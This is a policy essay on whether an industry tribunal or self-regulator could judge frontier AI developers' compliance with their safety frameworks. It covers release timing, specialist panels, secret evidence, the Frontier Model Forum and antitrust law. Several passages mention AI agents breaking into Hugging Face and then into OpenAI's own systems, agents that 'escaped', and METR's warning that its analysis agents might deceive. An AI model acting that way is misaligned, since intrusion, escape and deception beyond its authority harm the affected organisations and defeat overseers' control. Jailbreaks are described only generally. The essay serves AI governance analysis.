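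At that pace, a case as long as the PMCPA's 52-week average would span seven releases. A tribunal that received the Midas Project's complaint on 10 February 2026 would not rule until February 2027. Even at the PMCPA's more recent 34 weeks, the ruling would come in early October, after the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra. METR found that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

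A tribunal would have to be extremely fast to rule before a release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, confirmed this on 1 September and released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first official suspicion. The US advertising tribunal has 20 business days just to write up an ordinary decision, which would take up all of that time.

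After a release, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it. By the time the tribunal rules, most users will probably have moved to a newer model. The tribunal could still fine the developer, which might make it more careful next time, but a fine a year later is a poor substitute if the threshold is meant to prevent a dangerous release.

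A tribunal could order a developer to hold back a model while it considered the case. It would have less evidence at that stage than at the end, and the developer could lose weeks of sales and its lead over competitors if the order was a mistake. Such orders would be easier to justify if they were short and applied only when the developer had skipped a required test, since a panel can check whether it did in a day or two.

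### What specialist panels can settle

Businesses often hand technical disputes to specialists, which suggests that specialists could judge disputes over capability thresholds too. In expert determination, the parties to a contract agree to let an independent expert decide a particular point, such as the value of shares or the quality of a cargo. The expert can investigate directly and often needs weeks rather than months. English courts generally uphold the decision even if the expert made a mistake, as long as the expert answered the question set in the contract.

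Expert determination works well when the parties have agreed in advance what to measure and how. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), an English case about a cargo of gasoil, the contract named a method for measuring the oil's density, but the inspector used a newer and more precise one. The Court of Appeal ruled that the result did not bind the parties because the inspector had not followed their instructions. In AI, the parties usually disagree about the method too, and OpenAI's framework lets the company change its tests as the science improves.

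More recently, in November 2026, Anthropic published several results that one of its models had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The most alarming was a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. That month, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the two main US standards. The group expected the attack to improve, however, and advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant encryption.

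So a specialist panel can answer a very hard question quickly. But the cryptographers had several advantages that a panel in a threshold dispute would lack. The standards were public and did not change while the panel worked, and a computer had already checked the proofs. Nobody was accused of wrongdoing, so the panel did not have to interpret a promise, decide who bore the burden of proof or choose a penalty.

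The panel also had an easier question to answer, because it had to say only whether a particular attack broke particular standards. A threshold dispute is more like asking whether any attack could break them, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The cryptographers did not promise that no attack could. They expected the attack to improve, which is similar to OpenAI's admission that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability.

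An AI tribunal could still use specialists well if it gave them narrower questions. For example, it could ask whether a model can exploit at least three of 20 recently disclosed flaws, given 300 attempts at each and a specified set of tools. Experts with access to the model could probably answer that in days. The tribunal would then decide what the framework required and whether the developer had broken it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, interpreting the wording took careful reading more than engineering skill, so the tribunal could have handled that while the experts tested for autonomy.

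The developers would have to agree on the test beforehand, and it would soon go out of date. Independent testers could keep it current by choosing new tasks shortly before each release, under fixed rules about difficulty and the number of attempts. Some of the people who could do this already work closely with a developer. In November OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations to work on its premises and assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Assessors who already know the models could start on a complaint at once, but the tribunal would need other assessors if the complaint was that their own assessment had missed something.

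## Hearing a case on hazardous or secret evidence

A panel ruling on a disputed safety test has to see how the testers ran it, and some of those details could help an attacker. For example, a former employee might complain that a developer's protections against biological misuse don't work, and attach a prompt that gets past them. The panel needs the prompt to judge the complaint, but it can't print the prompt in its decision or send it to everyone involved.

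Hazardous evidence is relevant to the case but could help someone cause serious harm if it got out. Other evidence is secret for commercial or legal reasons.

| Evidence | Who could see it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber test results that could help an attacker | The developer's own testers, and vetted specialists on secure machines | Perhaps for ever in biology; in cyber, often until a software fix |
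| Unpatched weaknesses in safeguards | The developer, and other developers whose models share the weakness | Until the developers fix it |
| Trade secrets | The owner, and outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement, but not a rival's engineers or managers | Until rivals catch up |
| Classified government findings | People with the right clearance whom the government agrees to tell | Until the government declassifies them |

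In biological and cyber tests, the score is usually harmless. OpenAI published GPT-5.3-Codex's results on simulated network break-ins, for example, and they are no use to an attacker. The transcripts are dangerous because a model may have explained in them how to get past a difficult step. A panel could decide whether a test took place before release without seeing the transcripts, but it would need them to decide whether the testers had tried hard enough.

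The law is strictest about classified findings. If a government agency concluded that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, panel members would need clearances to read the agency's reasons. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances required for sensitive cyber and biological testing, and that the SEC lacks the infrastructure to handle such work. Foreign experts therefore couldn't sit on the panel, and a developer's foreign engineers couldn't help answer the finding.

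### What a tribunal loses by keeping quiet

A court can enforce its order even if it keeps its reasons secret, but a voluntary tribunal has little besides publicity to enforce its decisions, as the PMCPA found when Theramex left. If the tribunal publishes only that a developer broke a clause on biological safeguards, customers can't tell whether the developer missed a signature or built a model that would help a terrorist. They might ignore the decision or panic, so the penalty would depend on their guess as much as on the breach.

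Published reasons also supply precedents and let outsiders check whether the tribunal is fair. An AI tribunal would issue too few rulings for critics to detect bias by counting outcomes, so critics would have to read its reasoning closely. INPO functions with confidential ratings, but it has the backing of a government regulator.

The complainant may also be a competitor. If Google complained about Anthropic's tests, Google's engineers would be well placed to spot a flaw in Anthropic's answer, but they would also be the people Anthropic least wanted to read it. The PMCPA's rule of showing the complainant the company's evidence would be unworkable in such a case.

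Keeping evidence from the complainant is less unfair than keeping it from the accused, though. In the English competition case *Infederation Limited v Google LLC*, Roth (2020) cited the principle that a party has a right to know the case against it and the supporting evidence. An accused AI developer usually knows the evidence because it produced it. The US advertising tribunal also lets only the accused withhold evidence. Under BBB National Programs' rules, it ignores anything a challenger wants to keep from the advertiser.

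Classified findings reverse the positions, because the government's evidence could count against a developer that isn't allowed to read it.

### Letting a few people see the file

A confidentiality ring is a list of named people who may see certain documents if they promise not to pass them on. In the case before Roth, a price-comparison site called Foundem accused Google of unfairly pushing it down the search results. The two sides had agreed on three rings. Foundem's founders were in the outermost ring. The middle ring included outside lawyers and economists, and Foundem's side had only ten named outside lawyers in the innermost.

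Foundem then asked the court to admit Philipp Klöckner, an expert who advised websites on how to rise in search rankings. Google accepted that Klöckner wouldn't deliberately break a promise, but it worried that an adviser can't forget what he has read and might use it for other clients without noticing. Arguing about this one expert took a full day in court.

Brick Court Chambers reports that Roth gave Google a choice between showing Klöckner the material and giving up the form it had chosen for its attempt to have parts of the claim thrown out. If Google showed him the material, the court would have to trust him to work out what he could conscientiously do for his other clients.

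An AI tribunal would see many experts in Klöckner's position, because people who can assess one developer's tests often advise another. The choice Roth offered would suit such a tribunal well. A developer that used a secret test to defend itself would have to either let an independent expert examine the test or stop relying on it.

Companies also claim secrecy too readily. Google at first restricted 20 of its 25 exhibits, then relaxed some of those restrictions. Latham & Watkins' *High Court Rules on Confidentiality Claims in Competition Proceedings* (2020) quotes Roth's complaint about "an increasing tendency for excessive confidentiality claims". The US advertising tribunal has had the same problem, according to The Rose Sheet's *NAD Fed Up With ‘Confidentiality’ Cop-Outs*. Someone on an AI panel's staff would have to check each claim and know enough about AI to recognise a real secret.

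A confidentiality ring works tolerably well for trade secrets, but it is much riskier for dangerous material. If each member has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, a ring of 25 people has about a 2.5% chance of at least one leak, and a ring of five has about 0.5%. A developer might accept a 2.5% risk to a trade secret, but nobody should accept it for instructions that could help kill thousands of people. The ring for those instructions would have to be tiny, and might have to exclude the parties' own lawyers. A court can also punish a leak as contempt, while a private tribunal would have to sue for breach of contract, long after the damage was done.

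### Blacking out parts of the decision

The tribunal could instead publish its decision with the dangerous parts removed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an SRO that enforces rules for the power grid, used to post redacted filings on penalties for breaches of its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 electricity companies' trade groups argued that publication could help "malicious actors". Utility Dive reports that NERC and its federal supervisor agreed, and that NERC decided to stop posting even the redacted versions. The supervisor still receives the filings, but a voluntary AI tribunal that stopped publishing would have no supervisor to read its decisions.

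Redaction is harder in a small industry. If a tribunal had only three member companies, readers would know which one was "Company A, which released a coding model in early February". Even when the tribunal blacks out the method, attackers who read that a safeguard failed learn that there is something to look for.

A summary is often better than a fully redacted page. If an advertiser withholds data without summarizing it, the challenger has strong grounds for an appeal. An AI developer's summary could disclose how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and how often it succeeded, without describing the tasks. A reader could then judge whether the testing was thorough, but not whether the tasks were the right ones.

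### A lawyer for the party outside the room

In national security cases in Britain's civil courts, the government can rely on evidence that the other side doesn't see, while a special advocate sees it and represents that side's interests (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that courts couldn't use this closed procedure in ordinary damages claims without Parliament's permission, which Parliament gave in 2013. An industry tribunal wouldn't need a statute, because its members could agree to closed hearings when they joined.

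Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the system in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that almost none of the cases that used it could have gone ahead without it, and that confidentiality rings would not have been an adequate substitute.

The secrecy sometimes helped the weaker side. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged Britain's licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Ouseley thought the group could not have won if the judges had been unable to read the closed material, because they would have presumed that the government had acted properly. A campaign group that accused an AI developer of poor testing would be in a similar position and might do better with a closed hearing than with an open one that left out the test results.

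Closed procedures cause delay because the court has to alternate between open and closed sessions and write two judgments. LetterOne, an investment company, challenged a government order made under a law on investments that threaten national security. The government applied for a closed procedure in April 2023, and the court gave its open and closed judgments in November 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Those 19 months would be far too long for a dispute about a model that its developer will soon replace. In a Northern Irish claim for wrongful arrest, more than nine years passed between the police's application for a closed procedure and the judgment.

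Many damages claims settled after the government knew what it would have to disclose but before it disclosed anything. An accused developer would have the same incentive to settle just before a panel ordered it to disclose something embarrassing. Ouseley wanted special advocates to join the settlement talks because they are the only people on the excluded side who know how strong the secret evidence is.

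Special advocates are also scarce. The Law Gazette reported that 25 of them, including 16 senior barristers, told the government in 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until it dealt with defects in the system. An AI tribunal would need people who understood model testing, had no ties to any developer and, for classified findings, held clearances, but it could offer them perhaps two cases a year.

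A standing panel experienced with secret evidence would avoid some of the delay. Britain has one, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission. Parliament let it hear challenges to certain exclusion and citizenship decisions, including cases that might otherwise have been impossible to try. Such a panel protects classified material well, but the parties get little say over who judges them, and a US version for AI would have to exclude foreign experts.

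### What AI developers already share in private

Frontier developers do exchange hazardous information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out three categories in March 2025:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the people trying to break into models or manipulate them, and their methods
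- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Only the forum's members receive the information. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of such prompts, among other things. It described some of the tools the forum hoped to develop and share as "too sensitive to release publicly". The forum also planned a pilot with AI companies outside its membership. So competitors can evidently share dangerous material when they all benefit.

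They agreed to do so only for limited purposes, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as designing better tests and repairing a company's own weaknesses, but judging another member is not among them. If Google learned through this channel that Anthropic's safeguards had a weakness, it could check its own models for the same weakness, but it apparently couldn't use the information in a complaint.

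That restriction is sensible, because companies would share much less if they expected a rival to use the information against them. The Frontier Model Forum gives fear of penalties, legal liability and competitive harm as reasons why companies stop sharing. A tribunal would therefore need a separate channel for evidence. Keeping the two channels apart would be awkward for a safety team that had read something in one and wanted to base a complaint on it in the other, which is Klöckner's problem again.

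### The terms of METR's investigation

A neutral expert can read a secret file and report their findings without giving the file to either side. The nearest example in AI is METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, far quicker than any of the closed court cases.

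METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They also agreed that METR would not assess OpenAI's internal investigation, its planned remedies or the effectiveness of its safeguards, although a tribunal would want to know about the safeguards first.

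OpenAI also supplied the evidence. The investigators couldn't search its systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they questioned nine of its researchers. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI produced a broader one of nearly 1,200. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. From this it estimated that the agents in its files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any panel that depends on the accused for its documents could use the same check if it has a second record to sample from.

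There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two under investigation. METR warned that it could not rule out deception by these agents. That risk would be a serious problem for a tribunal, which would do better to use a model from a developer with no stake in the case, if it could find one.

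OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the broad scope and terms of the work. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could say whether the cuts mattered. It states at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

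METR said it relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. That would be a fair demand for an investigation meant to reach a verdict. But METR was answering factual questions, and OpenAI was free to refuse, so tougher terms might have produced no report.

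### Whether a short public finding is enough

Most of the AI disputes so far, such as those over xAI's coding model and Google's Deep Think, would need little secrecy, and a panel could publish nearly all of its reasons. Disputes about elicitation or failed safeguards are harder, because the decisive evidence may be a transcript that nobody should publish.

In those cases a confidential hearing could still get the problem fixed, and the panel could privately warn other developers with the same weakness. But suppose the panel publishes only that the developer had inadequate biological tests and has since improved them. A strict panel and a lenient one could both have published that finding, so it would do little to show that the tribunal was fair.

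The finding would be more convincing if the panel decided what to remove, after hearing the developer's objections, and stated whether it left out anything important. The panel should also write full reasons and keep them for later panels. The Royal Courts of Justice in London has a library of closed judgments for this purpose. Developers would get little guidance from rulings they couldn't read, so the panel would need to publish at least the general rule it applied.

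The tribunal could publish the rest once the evidence was no longer sensitive. Ouseley opposed releasing closed judgments later because losing parties might try to reopen their cases, and he thought the public would benefit only marginally. The benefit would be larger for an AI tribunal, which has few other ways to show that it is fair. A weakness in a safeguard may also need to stay secret for only a few weeks, until the developer fixes it.

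Some biological evidence may never be safe to publish. When a decision relies on such evidence, somebody outside the industry should read the full decision and say publicly whether the reasons support the result. This would be a small job for the US government's AI testing centre because there would be so few cases. But the developers would have to agree to it, because a voluntary tribunal couldn't force them.

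## Why the Frontier Model Forum does not judge its members

Frontier AI already has an industry body that could have become a tribunal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. In more than three years, the forum has published nothing resembling a ruling on a member. If the law is the only obstacle, Congress could change it, but if the cause lies in the industry itself, a new body would probably have the same problem.

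### What the forum does instead

The Frontier Model Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations among other groups, and it says it does not lobby. Members' fees fund it, and its income rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025.

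Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Frontier Model Forum under a board with one representative from each member company. According to the forum's December 2025 annual report, four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's representative, for instance, was its head of global affairs. These are sensible choices for a body that talks to governments, but few people would pick them to decide whether a biological test was thorough enough.

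The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces advice. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects from measuring computing power to security for AI agents. The AI Safety Fund awarded $4 million in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million in its second. One recipient built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone fix a failing virus experiment. An outside institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down, and the forum then took over.

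In November 2026 the forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The headline of Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) compares the method to CVSS, the scale security engineers use to rate software flaws. The rating applies to the jailbreak rather than the company, so a developer whose model had a very severe jailbreak would not have broken any forum rule.

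### A test that companies take once

The Frontier Model Forum does judge companies when they apply to join. An applicant must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and provide evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's release.

The forum's governance and membership pages describe no procedure for complaining about a member or for finding that one has broken a commitment, and no power to expel one. Its bylaws may let it end a membership, as trade associations' bylaws often do, but that power alone would fall well short of a procedure for hearing evidence and giving reasons.

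In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. An outsider might reasonably have asked whether it still met the forum's entry criteria. It probably did, because its reviews could still delay a release, but the forum had no published way for outsiders to raise the question.

### A task the founders left out

The simplest explanation is that nobody gave the forum the job of judging its members. At the launch, Amodei described its role as coordinating best practices and sharing research (Campus Technology, 2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* quotes the founding instruction to set up secure ways of sharing information about safety and risks. Neither statement mentions disputes.

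That explains why the forum's staff don't hear cases, but not why the founders didn't set up a way to hear them. They could have done so, since they had not yet written the charter or the governance framework when they announced the forum. They also promised an advisory board within months, according to Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*. The forum's current description of its governance mentions the executive director and the board of member representatives, but no advisory board.

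It is also well documented that the forum's members control its board and budget. It is only an inference that this control keeps the forum from judging them, but a natural one, because the six companies would have to create a body that might rule against them. The British drug industry created such a body, the PMCPA, so control by members doesn't make a tribunal impossible. But members have to give up some of that control to create one, which the forum's members have not done.

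The forum's small budget is a poor explanation for its lack of rulings, since its members are rich enough to pay for a bigger forum if they want one. The current budget could not fund many investigations. METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of free access to models, which alone would come to 13% of the forum's annual income.

### What antitrust law would stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If a group of six AI companies fined a member or kept its model off the market, that member could argue that its rivals had conspired to weaken it. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing each one's effects on competition, so the companies couldn't be sure beforehand how a court would rule.

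Acting for the sake of safety might not protect the Forum's members from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An antitrust expert cited that case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) as a reason for agencies not to weigh gains in safety against lost competition.

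The forum clearly worries about antitrust law and designed its information sharing to comply with it. Chris Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. In December 2024, the two US antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. An analysis in Lawfare argues that even a perceived risk can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics mentions a possible example from that analysis, a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models that were already public.

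All of this concerns sharing information or testing models together. The forum's public documents don't give antitrust law as the reason it has no power to judge members, so that explanation is an inference.

The danger became more concrete in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and want triple damages. They took nearly all their evidence from public statements. For example, they cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations between companies would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the companies' safety worries are fake.

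This lawsuit can't explain a decision the founders made in 2023, and it is about a slowdown rather than a ruling. It shows that companies can be sued for cooperating on safety, but it also contains the best evidence that fear of antitrust law doesn't stop them when they want to cooperate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Anthropic also went ahead with Project Glasswing, a consortium that finds and fixes security flaws in critical software. Singh warned in ProMarket that the consortium could itself break antitrust law.

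The US advertising tribunal is also subject to the Sherman Act and has published rulings on competitors for decades. It relies on referrals to the government rather than fines from rivals. The legal risk depends heavily on what happens after a ruling. If the forum published an opinion that OpenAI had broken its safety framework and let customers decide how to respond, the risk would probably be small. Making OpenAI forfeit a bond would be riskier. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded to the opinion by agreeing to remove OpenAI's models from their clouds, a court could well treat that as a boycott.

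Antitrust law therefore explains the forum's lack of penalties well but its lack of published opinions poorly. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Chamber of Commerce's experts most commonly thought that the companies need guidance from the agencies but not an exemption. One thought a standard-setting body could address safety concerns under current law.

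### How far the proposed exemption would help

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced an antitrust exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Schnabel and Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that such a bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names the forum as one of the bodies through which companies could coordinate and lists Google as a supporter of the bill.

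The bill would exempt companies' exchanges of information or assistance about serious AI security risks. It would also exempt agreements between companies to delay or limit a model's development or release to reduce such a risk, if they first described the risk and the proposed restriction to the Justice Department. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

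The bill wasn't written for a tribunal and would only partly suit one. An order to hold back a dangerous model could qualify as an agreement to delay a release. A fine for breaking a promise probably wouldn't be protected, because it is neither an exchange of information nor a limit on a model. The protection for sharing information also excludes boycotts, so it wouldn't cover members who refused to deal with a company they had expelled. The bill might therefore protect a tribunal's most drastic order without reducing the legal risk of its ordinary penalties. It would also be harder to rely on if the panel included competitors, because the accused company could argue that those competitors wanted the delay for their own benefit.

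Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators tried to add such an exemption to the defence bill, but the idea has powerful opponents. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown, which is very different from permission to judge one another.

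### Findings that end up in court

A forum ruling against a member would help anyone suing that company. OpenAI faces suits from several states and more than a dozen private plaintiffs, and a finding by its own industry that it had skipped a safety test would strengthen their position. A dispute over a company's own framework can also overlap with a legal one. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and California law.

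Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and a ruling against it by the forum raises that chance to 15%. The ruling has an expected cost of $50 million, even if the forum imposes no penalty. The forum would have little control over this cost, which would depend on who was suing the developer at the time.

This explanation is plausible, but it is also an inference. The forum has said that fear of legal liability discourages companies from sharing information, but it hasn't said that this fear discourages rulings. Drug companies and advertisers pay for tribunals even though they also get sued. But their cases usually concern material the public has already seen, such as an awards booklet, so a plaintiff's lawyer would learn little from the rulings. A ruling about a failed AI safeguard might describe internal tests that the lawyer didn't know existed.

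Congress could deal with much of this by keeping the findings out of court. US law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil damages cases. Lawyers could still read an AI ruling and look for the same facts elsewhere.

### Missing standards and missing companies

The forum also lacks settled rules to apply. Of its 18 issue briefs, eight have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title. Even the jailbreak ratings are a first version, open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that before these ratings the industry had no agreed method for judging how serious a jailbreak was. The forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. A tribunal would need to know this too, because the outcome of a case should not depend on who is on the panel.

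This is a good reason not to rule on hard technical questions, but some questions are easy. In August 2024, the Frontier Model Forum noted that all its members had committed at the Seoul summit that May to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Anyone could have checked the members' websites to see whether they had done so. The forum instead published briefs on what a framework should contain and how to set thresholds. These were useful to companies writing a framework, but the forum left it to outsiders to check who had published one and how good it was.

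The forum also can't judge companies that don't belong to it. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers that make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A member might fairly object to rules that don't apply to its competitors. But five of the seven past disputes counted earlier were about members, three about OpenAI and two about Google, so the forum could have considered those without admitting anyone new. The other two were about xAI.

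No government has required the forum to judge its members either. In July 2026 the White House was still discussing voluntary standards with the developers and was reportedly considering an independent regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The members have therefore been free to go without a tribunal, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to, since British drug companies and American advertisers submit to tribunals that no statute requires them to accept.

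### A badge that is hard to lose

The remaining explanation is that the members prefer a body that can't rule against them. They haven't stated this preference in any document, and would be unlikely to. The best evidence is that the forum has avoided checks that would take little work and carry little legal risk. For example, it could publish a short statement each year on whether every member still met the entry criteria. This would require no fines or secret evidence, and no new standard, because the forum wrote the criteria itself. Nothing in its list of publications looks like such a statement.

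The forum does not judge its members, which fits the suspicion that it exists mainly for their image. It says it looks for companies with "a proven commitment to AI safety", so membership suggests that a company takes safety seriously, but the forum has published no procedure for revoking membership. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have similarly shielded its more polluting members from criticism.

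Early critics worried more about influence. The headline of Confino's Fortune article, published on the day of the launch, described the forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. By that standard, the forum does some lobbying. Meserole promised Congress that he would not push specific policies, and then advised it to build on existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones. The advice may well be right, but it also serves the forum's interests, because the forum runs one of those channels.

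The suspicion explains the missing complaints procedure better than it explains the work the forum has done. A company that only wanted good publicity could have funded something that attracts more attention than a taxonomy of biological safety tests. Governments and academics can use the Virology Capabilities Test on the members' models, and the results may embarrass the members. The forum probably does honest technical work and also makes its members look good. The members' preference may not be fixed, since three of them are now planning a separate standards body.

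### What a new law could change

| Reason for not judging | Evidence | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| The founders didn't give the forum the task | Documented | Give the task to the forum or to another body |
| Members control the board and budget | Control documented, its effect inferred | Require independent judges and a compulsory levy |
| Antitrust risk | Worry documented, its effect on judging inferred | Remove most of the risk |
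| Plaintiffs could use the findings | Inferred | Keep the findings out of court |
| No agreed standard | Documented for technical questions | Require a common code, but not make the tests reliable |
| Some developers are outside | Documented | Compel those that do business in the country |
| No government requires it | Documented | Require it |
| Members prefer not to be judged | Inferred | Override the preference |

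In theory, a law could remove most of the obstacles. A narrow law that dealt only with antitrust and liability would achieve much less. It would free the forum to judge its members, but the same six companies would still decide whether it did, and the law would give them no reason to agree. Even under a very broad law, it would still be difficult to measure what a model can do, there would still be few rivals, and some of them would still own stakes in others.

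A law that forced the Frontier Model Forum to judge its members could also backfire. If the members had to belong to a body that could punish them, they might keep paying their fees but stop sharing any information with it.

### Whether judging would spoil the sharing

Firms may share more with a body that can't use what they say against them. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information voluntarily and continuously, in several directions, and often before anything has gone wrong. They report an incident after it happens, to a government body or similar authority, usually because a law or agreement requires it.

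The forum warns against mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting. If taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report, a company would sensibly share less. The forum also thinks near misses generally belong in the voluntary channel, because many are too minor for a formal report but still worth knowing about. A tribunal would create a worse version of the same problem, because forum members would be giving evidence to their own judges.

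Members might share fewer warnings if the forum judged them. Suppose each of the six members finds ten weaknesses a year that the others ought to hear about, and shares eight because doing so carries no penalty. That makes 48 warnings a year. If the forum could use a warning against the company that sent it, each company might share only two, and the total would fall to 12. If the forum made two rulings a year, each would have to do more good than the 18 warnings lost for it. A ruling that kept a very dangerous model off the market could easily do that, but not one that came a year late and criticised a model nobody used any more.

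The value of the warnings is hard to judge. The forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its member firms, but the confidentiality that encourages companies to share also prevents outsiders from checking. Much of the shared information concerns attackers, such as rivals that train their own models on another company's outputs without permission, known as adversarial distillation. A company loses little by warning others about such attacks, so a better test of candour would be whether it promptly told its rivals that its own agents had escaped.

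The candour argument, even if it is right, shows only that the forum itself should not be the judge. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, while the Federal Aviation Administration is the agency that punishes pilots. The forum's own brief supports a similar division, treating information sharing and incident reporting as complementary and giving oversight to the authorities that receive the reports. The forum could therefore continue as it is while another body heard complaints.

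Members might still fear that rivals would base complaints on their confidential warnings. The judging body could reduce that fear by requiring a company that complained about a competitor's weakness to show with dated records that it had found the weakness independently.

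## The 2026 plans for a self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Between April and September 2026, a law student, the US Treasury and several AI companies took up the idea of a new regulator modelled on FINRA. The plans became less demanding as they came closer to happening. The earliest would have made membership compulsory and put a government agency in charge. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government oversight and so no legal power to make anyone join.

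### From an article to a working group

In April, Thomas proposed turning the Frontier Model Forum itself into the regulator. Congress would create an agency to supervise the forum and require every large developer to join. Thomas called the forum a "proto-SRO" that lacked only legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

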